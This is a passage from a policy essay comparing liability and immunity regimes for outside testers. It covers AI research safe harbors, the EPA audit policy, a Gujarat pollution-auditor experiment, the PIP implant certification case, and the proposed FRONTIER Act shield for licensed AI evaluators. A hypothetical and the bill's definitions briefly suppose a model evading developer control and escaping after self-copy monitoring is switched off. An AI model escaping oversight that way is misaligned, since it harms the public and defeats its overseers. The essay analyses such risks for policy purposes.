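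On January 20, 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise that companies can make to protect AI researchers. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". That policy covers tests for security flaws, and a model can give biased answers without necessarily having a security flaw. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* avoids this gap by covering tests for any "unintended outcome". A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, exempts them from terms that would interfere with the work, and agrees to vouch for them if someone else takes legal action.

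The statement omits most of the account protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It exempts researchers from the terms, which removes one reason to suspend their accounts, but it includes no right of appeal and no commitment to restore access. It also does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith, although HackerOne's separate guide advises companies not to decide alone. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and third parties "are not bound" by it. A researcher testing an AI agent that can browse the web or send email would therefore need to keep the agent away from other people's computers.

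HackerOne (2026) claims in its announcement that adopting the framework leads to "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes", but gives no figures. It lists Anthropic as a customer but does not say whether Anthropic has adopted the AI promise.

CyberScoop reported at the time of the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over security research. OpenAI chose outside testers through an application process and commissioned their work, which for some was only five to ten hours a year. It accepted separate applications for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability and barred them from revealing it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. Testers chosen by a developer face little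 legal risk from that developer, but they have less freedom to decide what to examine.

American protections may also do little for researchers who face legal action abroad. The Justice Department's policy does not bind foreign prosecutors, and Longpre and colleagues wrote their model promise around American statutes. HackerOne based its promise for ordinary security research partly on recommendations from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those recommendations may influence national laws, but they do not prevent a prosecution. In the 2017 survey, companies in other countries had threatened several researchers. One had been warned of arrest on entering China, after a company there had invited them to speak.

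## Inspection of factories and medical devices: immunity, licenses, payment and rechecks

Safe harbors replace the threat of a lawsuit with conditions on how researchers work. Governments that depend on private inspectors have tried other ways to keep them careful, including licenses, random checks and changes to who pays them. Governments have also offered to forgive violations that companies find and report themselves. Pollution control and medical devices provide evidence on how well these methods work where lawsuits do little to keep inspectors careful.

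### Forgiveness for companies that inspect themselves

Suppose a paint factory finds in its own records that it has been storing solvent waste without a permit. If it tells the government, it may have to pay a fine it could otherwise have escaped. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy to make such disclosures less costly. As Stafford (2005) explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency cancels or reduces the civil penalty if the factory found the violation through a documented audit, disclosed it and corrected it within 60 days. The agency may also decide not to recommend prosecution.

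The policy does not cover crimes, repeated violations or violations that threaten serious harm. The factory must also pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. A factory that discovers a violation outside a systematic audit program can have at most 75 percent of the rest of its fine waived, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004).

All but a few states have their own laws, policies or rules to encourage such audits, according to STERC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for industrial companies. Some waive or reduce penalties, while others grant a privilege that keeps audit findings out of court and administrative hearings. Waiving penalties does not by itself stop a neighbor from suing the paint factory over contaminated water, but a privilege could deprive that neighbor of the best evidence.

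The EPA has refused to make audit reports privileged, so companies still worry that the reports could be used as evidence against them. Critics also complain that the federal policy is only a guideline, with no enforceable promises. The Justice Department's policy on security researchers has the same weakness.

In these cases, the company doing the testing is also the one that broke the law. It is protected from penalties for violations it finds, whereas an independent tester needs protection from claims over hazards it misses. Self-audit laws therefore show what people look for and report when the law rewards disclosure, but they provide little evidence about whether immunity makes outside testers careless.

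### More audits, but perhaps less compliance

Stafford's model shows how forgiveness can increase audits and reduce compliance at the same time. Suppose a factory that spends nothing on compliance has a 50 percent chance of committing a violation, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching it. If the fine and cleanup together cost $500,000, the factory loses $50,000 on average. If an audit costs $10,000 and a factory that discloses a violation pays only $20,000 for the reduced fine and cleanup, auditing and disclosing any violation costs $20,000 on average.

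| Cost of complying from the start | Choice without the policy | Choice with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Comply | Comply |
| $30,000 | Comply | Audit, then disclose and correct any violation |
| $80,000 | Risk a fine | Audit, then disclose and correct any violation |

The policy improves the behavior of the third factory, which would otherwise leave a violation uncorrected unless inspectors found it. But the second factory stops preventing violations and instead corrects them afterward. The environment benefits overall if there are enough factories of the third kind, or if quick correction prevents most of the harm. Regulators could also use the inspections they save to watch other factories more closely.

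Deliberate violations are different because the company already knows about them without an audit. A factory that dumps waste to save money will rarely report itself if it then has to pay for the cleanup, so Stafford expects the policy to have little effect on such cases.

### What companies disclosed and whether they complied

STERC counts more than 1,150 companies that disclosed possible violations at more than 5,400 facilities under the federal policy. The EPA's 2002 enforcement report highlighted a 26 percent increase in the number of companies disclosing violations. These figures do not show how many additional audits the policy produced. They exclude audits that found nothing to disclose, and some factories may already have been doing audits and only begun reporting the results.

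The disclosures were also mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that the typical one involved a violation such as failing to file a required report. These violations were less serious than those the EPA discovered itself, judging by the fines before any reduction. A missing report can still matter, for example if local officials need to know about a store of toxic chemicals. Companies may be searching mainly for violations they can admit with little consequence, or correcting the serious ones without disclosing them. The policy's exclusions would also keep many serious violations out of the count.

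Stafford compared compliance with hazardous-waste rules before and after the federal policy and found no significant evidence of a change. Two later studies examined the audits themselves, with different results. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, found better compliance with air-pollution rules at factories whose parent companies, all large S&P 500 firms, had audit programs. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, found no significant long-run effect on compliance among Michigan manufacturers.

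Both studies tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to audit. Their results may differ because of the rules they studied, the time they allowed for an effect, or how they identified audits, since a parent company's program may not reach every factory. A later paper, *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2015), found that the estimated effect changed after accounting for a company's reasons to run all its factories the same way.

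In Michigan, factories with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. A voluntary program can therefore miss the places where inspection would be most useful, even when it protects the people who inspect.

### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

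The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and the regulator could then void that auditor's reports for other factories.

In practice, factories could buy favorable reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did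 not act on them, and lost.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the factories for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. Four things changed for the chosen factories:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
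- A central pool of money, which the researchers raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

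Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same place soon afterward. The results below include readings for particulates, which are fine solid matter in the smoke from factory boilers.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
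| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the rechecks showed that 59 percent did. The new system eliminated about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better firms.

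Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. The difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

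The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest reports gave these factories the strongest reason to clean up, because the regulator punished them most severely. It threatened closure or ordered a power cutoff in more than 70 percent of its actions against factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of its actions against factories just over the limit. If the regulator had ignored bad readings, better audits might have changed little.

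### Why the parts of the reform cannot be fully separated

Every factory under the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers thought some would fail alone. A higher fee without rechecks might just enrich dishonest auditors. Rechecks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, because factories could choose whom to hire. Random assignment at too low a fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

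Reported pollution at factories under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution and became more honest when accuracy affected their pay. However, all the auditors in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so anything else that changed for them at the start of the second year could have contributed to the jump.

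Rechecks may also have helped on their own, though the evidence is tentative. Late in the study, auditors who had a reading recently rechecked at one factory under the old system became more accurate at other factories under that system, probably because they realized that checks were possible there too.

None of the four changes made auditors easier to sue. Under the old system, the threat of losing certification had not prevented false reports, perhaps because nobody was collecting the evidence needed to decertify an auditor. Under the new system, more auditors volunteered in both years than the researchers could use, which suggests that testers will accept closer scrutiny if the pay covers honest work.

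The experiment lasted only two years. If it had run longer, auditors might have begun colluding with the people who checked them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 of benefits, mostly from lower pollution, but they caution that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Breast implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for human use. European law required an approved private certifier, known as a notified body, to check implants before sale, and let the manufacturer choose which one. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

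The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes TÜV's duties. TÜV had to examine the design documents, inspect PIP's premises, and decide whether PIP's quality system would produce implants that met the legal requirements. It also had to return periodically to confirm that PIP was following that system. The law allowed TÜV to arrive unannounced, order tests and demand records, but did not require it to do so routinely.

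TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or asked anyone to inspect the implants. In March 2010 the French medicines regulator inspected the company and exposed the fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that the implants had been rupturing at an abnormal rate. The ruptures therefore helped reveal a fraud that TÜV had missed for ten years.

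Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that TÜV could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeals court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone and that certification was not meant to protect patients. Like Cardozo in *Ultramares*, it worried about extending liability indefinitely. It also thought that regular announced visits were enough when nothing had raised suspicion.

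Germany's highest civil court then asked the European court what the law required. The European court held that certification exists to protect patients and that certifiers have a duty "to be alert". If they see evidence that a device may break the rules, they must take all necessary steps. But they have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, and national law determines whether patients can sue them.

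Under this standard, a certifier had to investigate only after seeing signs of trouble, but TÜV never examined the records where such signs were likely to appear.

### The wait for compensation

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable for faulty breast implants. A lower court found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that an appeals court overturned that decision in July 2015, holding that TÜV had fulfilled its obligations. About 1,700 women then faced having to repay their compensation. Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reports that France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, spared them this in October 2018 by overturning the appeal ruling and ordering a retrial.

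In a separate case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 plaintiffs, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the same payment for more than 13,000 women in February 2021. It held that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had not bought enough approved gel to fill the implants it was making (DW's *PIP breast implants*, 2021). TÜV could have checked this by comparing purchase and production records, without testing any silicone. The check looks more obvious in hindsight, but it was much cheaper than a laboratory test.

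In May 2021 a Paris appeals court also found TÜV negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women. Their lawyer told Cyprus Mail (2021) that the ruling followed "10 years of waiting and fierce combat". The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants* reported that the women still did not know how much they would receive or when. The court rejected many of the claims, and TÜV's lawyer argued that its decision contradicted a January 2021 ruling by an appeals court in Versailles. The Court of Cassation later confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

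If 13,000 women each received €3,000, TÜV would pay €39 million. For this large sum to influence an inspection in 2005, the manager planning it would have had to anticipate a judgment 16 years later, from courts that disagreed about what the inspection should include. TÜV faced the threat of lawsuits throughout its work for PIP, and the threat did not lead it to examine the records.

Regulators have since tried to make certifiers' duties clearer. The European Commission recommended benchmarks for inspections and unannounced audits after finding that certifiers interpreted the law differently. A 2017 European Union regulation replaced the directive that had governed PIP's implants. When duties are specific, certifiers know what they must do before anyone is hurt, as they would under the minimum effort rule in the earlier worked example.

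### Substitutes for the threat of a lawsuit

Many Gujarat auditors reported false readings, while in the PIP case TÜV used a procedure that did not cover the places where the fraud was visible. A method that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the other.

| Substitute for liability | Information it uses | When it takes effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| License revocation | Whatever evidence of bad work reaches the regulator | After the regulator confirms the bad work | The regulator has no evidence, or has too few other testers |
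| Rechecks | A second examination of some products | Soon after the test | The second tester uses the same weak method or colludes with the first |
| Random assignment | None, since it only removes the client's choice of tester | Before the test | Clients pay testers secretly, or careless testers receive as much work as careful ones |
| Publication of methods | The tester's description of its work | When other experts read it | The tester did not do what it described, or the maker prepares for the test |
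| Monitoring by insurers | The tester's procedures and past claims | When the insurer sells or renews a policy | Claims are too rare to guide prices, or the insurer excludes the risk |

License revocation can threaten a tester's whole income, so it can discourage bad work even by a tester with too few assets to pay damages. But a regulator may be reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, especially over a single mistake. The regulator also needs some other way to learn about bad work. Gujarat's regulator had the power to remove dishonest auditors but still received false readings, because it did not routinely check them against anything. A law that combines a license with immunity, as the federal bill on AI evaluators would, therefore needs a way to detect bad work.

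Rechecks provide that information quickly when hazards are common. In Gujarat, the checks found that about 44 percent of pollution readings under the old system were over the limit. If ten such readings were independent, an auditor who reported them all as safe would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection.

The same number of rechecks reveals much less when hazards are rare. Suppose only 2 percent of products contain a dangerous flaw, and a tester passes all of them without testing them. Even if the second tester never misses a flaw, ten rechecks have only an 18 percent chance of including a flawed product. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take 149 rechecks, or about 15 years at ten a year.

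A regulator can learn more from each recheck in two ways. The first is to compare detailed measurements as well as the final result, as the Gujarat researchers did. Two sets of readings can disagree even if both are within the limit, and missing or invented measurements are evidence of carelessness whether or not the product is dangerous. The second is to plant flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman for paying inspectors according to whether they report changes that their employer has secretly made. In the earlier worked example, a fully careful tester would miss about one of ten planted flaws, while a tester that did nothing would miss all ten. The planted flaws must resemble real ones, though, and the tester must not be able to tell that they were planted.

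A second certifier using TÜV's method, an announced visit and a review of the quality system, would probably not have exposed PIP. Publishing the method could have helped, because an expert might have noticed that TÜV never compared gel purchases with production. But publication would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors already submitted their results in a standard format and invented some of them. Publishing every detail can also help a dishonest maker prepare, so a tester may need to disclose the general method in advance and keep the timing or the exact samples secret until afterward.

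Assigning testers at random removes their reason to please a particular client, but it does not make them skilled or thorough. It may also waste what a tester has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a company's books, and suggest that auditors in such fields stay with a client for more than a year. If only a few testers understand a product, random assignment may give the maker a tester much like the one it would have hired.

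Insurers could combine several of these methods by inspecting a tester's procedures, charging careless testers more and refusing to cover the worst. The PIP case shows little sign of this, although European law required certifiers to carry liability insurance. Insurers may also have no need to monitor a risk they can exclude. PIP's own insurer covered only people in France. When a German woman challenged that limit, the European court allowed it, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*.

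Monitoring by insurers also depends on lawsuits, because an insurer checks a tester's work when it expects to pay for the tester's mistakes. A liability cap with required coverage, like that in the SAFETY Act, preserves some of this incentive. Full immunity removes it for every claim it bars, so the insurer has reason to monitor only for the kinds of harm that people can still sue over.

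## Immunity for licensed AI evaluators: the proposed terms and their likely effects

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give licensed AI evaluators immunity from most claims over catastrophes and rely mainly on the license to keep them careful. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It applies to developers of frontier models, AI models that take an enormous amount of computing power to train. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

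The IVO would examine the developer's written plan for preventing catastrophes, along with its management, monitoring and safeguards. At least every six months, it would report whether these were good enough that the expected benefits of the developer's models outweighed their catastrophic risks. The developer and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable one.

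The immunity is in section 5(q) and takes up about two of the bill's 74 pages. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the licenses, subcontractors and penalties in section 5 but does not mention the immunity.

### Losses the immunity covers

A licensed IVO would be "immune from suit and liability" under federal and state law for losses from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

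- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The immunity therefore applies only to the most severe harms. If a model helps a terrorist kill 60 people, the families cannot sue the IVO for negligence. They can sue under ordinary law if the attack kills 40 and nobody else is hurt, but the IVO might still claim immunity by arguing that the risk of a larger attack had materialized. The bill does not settle that question.

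The word "foreseeable" could also cause trouble, because an IVO claiming immunity might have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, which is part of what victims must prove in a negligence suit. If a judge decided that nobody could have foreseen it, the immunity might not apply, but the negligence claim would probably fail too, so the IVO would mainly lose the money it spent defending itself.

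The bill also leaves unclear which models an IVO has "assessed", because it defines an assessment as a review of the developer's plan and practices. Courts would probably include every model the plan covered, since the immunity would otherwise protect almost nobody. It is harder to predict how they would treat a model that the developer finished after the IVO's last report.

The IVO needs a license only at the time of the assessment. If the Under Secretary later revokes the license because the assessment was poor, the IVO is still immune from claims over that assessment. The immunity also applies no matter who sues, so a developer that lost money in a catastrophe could not sue its IVO for breach of contract.

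### The exception for willful misconduct

The only exception to the immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill uses the definition of willful misconduct in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act), which protects people who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and tests in a health emergency. Under that definition, a person commits willful misconduct only if they act intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, know that there is no legal or factual justification, and disregard a known or obvious risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit. Under the Act, this standard is harder to meet than negligence or recklessness.

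If an evaluator skipped a test for biological weapons knowledge because a deadline was close, that would be careless and perhaps reckless, but a court might not consider meeting a deadline a wrongful purpose. An evaluator who deleted alarming results for a bribe would be much more likely to meet the definition.

Even a corrupt evaluator would owe nothing for property damage or other financial loss. If a bribed evaluator's client released a model that destroyed $3 billion of banks' equipment without hurting anyone, the banks could not sue the evaluator, although prosecutors could still charge the people involved. The *Limiting Liability for Critical Infrastructure Manufacturers Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill about wildfires, grants immunity in almost the same words, but the exception for willful misconduct in its general immunity clause is not limited to deaths and injuries.

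Injured people would have to prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence. In most civil suits, they need to show only that their account is more likely than not.

An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. This rule would protect an IVO that faithfully used a weak method, but not one that knowingly made a material misrepresentation, which the requirements forbid. Applicants for a license propose their own methods, so IVOs would help write the standard that later protects them, though the Under Secretary would have to approve each plan.

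An IVO would not lose its immunity just by breaking the rules. If it carelessly skipped part of its approved plan, for example, it would still be immune unless its conduct met the definition of willful misconduct.

### How a lawsuit would proceed

Victims could sue only in federal court. The court would generally apply the law of the state where the misconduct happened, whereas under the SAFETY Act courts usually apply the law of the place where people were hurt. If an evaluator in California hid a danger that later killed people in Ohio, the court would probably apply California law.

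Victims also could not demand documents or testimony from the IVO until the judge had ruled on its request to dismiss the case, or until its chance to make one had passed. This would save an IVO most of the cost of a groundless suit. It would also make a valid suit hard to start, because evidence that an evaluator acted intentionally is likely to be in its own files.

Little of that evidence would be public. Developers would publish the reports, but could remove trade secrets and information about security or safeguards. The Commerce Department's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. IVOs and developers would have to keep the full reports and supporting materials for only five years, and a disaster might happen after that.

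An insider could fill this gap. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### What the PREP Act adds to the comparison

The PREP Act combines its immunity with a government fund for deaths and serious injuries caused by a protected product. The government has rejected most of the COVID-19 claims it has decided, so the fund is a limited substitute for the right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would borrow the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct but would not create a fund.

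Companies developed and tested COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast under the PREP Act's liability protection. But the US government also paid for much of the work and agreed to buy doses before the trials were complete, so the speed cannot be credited to immunity alone. Few suits have tested the Act's definition of willful misconduct, so AI evaluators would have little precedent for judging what conduct it covers.

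### Evaluators without immunity

The bill would also require developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to have an outside auditor check each year whether they were following their own safety plans. This auditor would have to be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but would not need a license and so would get no immunity. The largest developers would need both this auditor and an IVO.

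Suppose a developer promises in its plan to monitor its models for attempts to copy themselves, and then switches the monitoring off. The compliance auditor and the IVO both fail to notice, and a model escapes and causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue the auditor, but not the IVO, for ordinary negligence, even though both had access to the same records. Some auditors might respond by applying for an IVO license, but the immunity probably would not cover their compliance work.

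The bill is less clear about whether subcontractors are immune. An IVO could hire specialists for part of an assessment, such as testing a model's knowledge of viruses. The immunity clause mentions only an IVO, which the bill defines as a licensed organization. The bill also provides that a subcontractor will "stand in the place of" the IVO, which might suggest that it shares the immunity, but the phrase appears in a paragraph about passing on obligations. A cautious specialist would want the IVO to promise to cover any damages. The regulation under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, expressly protects laboratories that test an approved product.

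The immunity clause also omits the IVO's employees. A senior official would have to sign each report and certify its accuracy, and victims might sue that person instead of the organization. Courts might extend the immunity to employees to stop victims from getting around it. The PREP Act avoids this problem by explicitly protecting employees and agents.

Nothing in the bill gives developers immunity or makes a favorable report a defense for them. Victims could still sue the developer.

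### What the license would control

Applicants for an IVO license would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources. But each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. The bill prohibits tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's results, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a system in which factories neither chose nor directly paid them.

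An IVO would also have few possible clients. Cosponsor Scott Franklin describes the bill as focusing on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. The US Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry, but the bill does not require it to study how accurate IVOs' reports are.

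The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make. There is no exception for an IVO that worked carefully and missed a problem nobody could have found.

This is similar to strict liability, except that the penalty is the loss of a license. But a catastrophe would not prove that the protection was inadequate, because the standard depends on how a model's anticipated benefits compare with the probability and size of its risks. Someone can reasonably accept a very small risk and be unlucky. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether the judgment was reasonable, much as a court does in a negligence case.

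The revocation rule could also make reports too cautious, as greater liability seems to have made credit ratings. An IVO that lists every conceivable weakness is more likely to keep its license after a failure than one that reports only the serious ones. A developer that receives a list of 200 weaknesses may not know which ones to fix.

The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This would allow the kind of recheck that exposed false readings in Gujarat. But the bill does not require rechecks, or require that a different IVO carry them out. If only two or three organizations held licenses, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one.

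Developers that violate section 5 could owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill includes no fines for IVOs, even for knowing misrepresentation. An IVO that knowingly misrepresents something could lose its license, and its staff could face prosecution because lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The bill also does not require IVOs to carry insurance, though the Under Secretary might try to require it under a general power to make rules for the licensing system.

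### From the June draft to the current rewrite

Obernolte and Trahan had released an earlier version, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that it also gave IVOs a liability shield. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs.

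In the draft, the IVO would have checked both whether a developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The July bill gave the first job to compliance auditors, who have no immunity because they need no license.

The draft would have ended the IVO system after three years and protected whistleblowers. The July bill has neither provision. An expiration date would have forced Congress to reconsider whether the system was working, although three years might be too short to learn much about rare disasters.

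LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that two House committees received the bill, H.R. 9925, on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December vote was possible. By mid-November, the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

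Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may continue without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. If Congress does not pass the July version before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce a bill again.

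Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline of the rewrite on November 19 but not the full text. The July bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The outline would preserve state laws that are more protective. It is not yet clear whether the rewrite will keep the immunity.

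If it does, the change regarding state laws would not necessarily help injured people, because Section 5(q) blocks claims under state law independently of the section on state regulation. A state could then have stricter safety rules than the federal government and still be unable to let its residents sue a licensed IVO for negligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on how federal rules should affect state laws or which core ideas a final bill would include.

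### California and Illinois

California has focused on how an audit affects the developer's liability. Its SB 813 would originally have given developers of certified models a defense against injury claims. In the version that became law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim over harm, so a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

The final law gives a developer less reason to look for a lenient auditor than the original proposal did. Approval could have been enough to defeat a lawsuit under the proposal, whereas under the final law a developer gains little from an audit that a court would not believe. The federal bill also lets victims sue the developer, but it makes it hard for them to sue the evaluator whose report the developer relied on.

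Another California bill, AB 1405, concerned auditors' conduct rather than their liability. It proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. In June, DLA Piper compared it with similar laws in California and New York and called it the only one of the three that does. Zweifel-Keegan notes that these state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, but those caps protect developers. Neither account mentions any immunity for auditors. The federal bill would give immunity to an auditor working under the Illinois law only if the auditor also had a federal license and was doing an IVO's work.

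### A missed weapons capability

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards are adequate, although the developer never tested whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus more contagious. A terrorist then gets that help from the model and kills 200 people with the virus. If the model provided information that was not publicly available, the IVO would be immune from negligence claims.

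Without the immunity, the families might have a real chance. The IVO would have done paid work that it knew was meant to protect the public, under a license that gave its judgment official weight. New Jersey's highest court relied on similar facts in the blood bank case. The families would still have to show that a better report would have led the developer to fix the safeguards in time.

With the immunity, plaintiffs would have to prove willful misconduct. Their best evidence might be an email showing that the IVO knew the test was missing and agreed to stay quiet to keep the client. But they would need some evidence of such misconduct before they could demand the IVO's emails. A hospital that spent millions treating survivors would have no claim against the IVO even if it found such an email.

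The families could still sue the developer. The IVO's immunity would matter most to them if the developer's money ran out or if the developer persuaded a court that it had reasonably relied on the IVO's report.

### A false alarm that stops a release

Suppose an IVO concludes that a new model is about to cause a catastrophe. The bill would require the IVO to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Suppose that after 45 days, experts discover that the IVO had misread its test results and the model was safe.

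A developer with $5 billion of revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day. If the 45-day suspension cost it a tenth of that revenue, it would lose about $20 million. The immunity would not protect the IVO from the developer's claim, because no catastrophe had occurred.

The developer might still lose. The Secretary decided to suspend the model, and the IVO was legally required to report its conclusion. Courts often protect people who report dangers to the government in good faith, and the IVO's contract might limit its liability to the developer. But the bill does not guarantee any of this, and a small IVO could not easily afford to fight a company of that size in court, even if it expected to win.

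An IVO with doubts about a model would therefore face a lawsuit from its client if it raised a false alarm, but would usually be safe from lawsuits if it missed a catastrophe. The risk of losing its license would encourage it to report its doubts, but an IVO that relied on one developer for most of its income might fear that developer more than the Under Secretary. Congress could reduce this problem by giving IVOs immunity for emergency reports made in good faith.

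### A test that reaches someone else's computers

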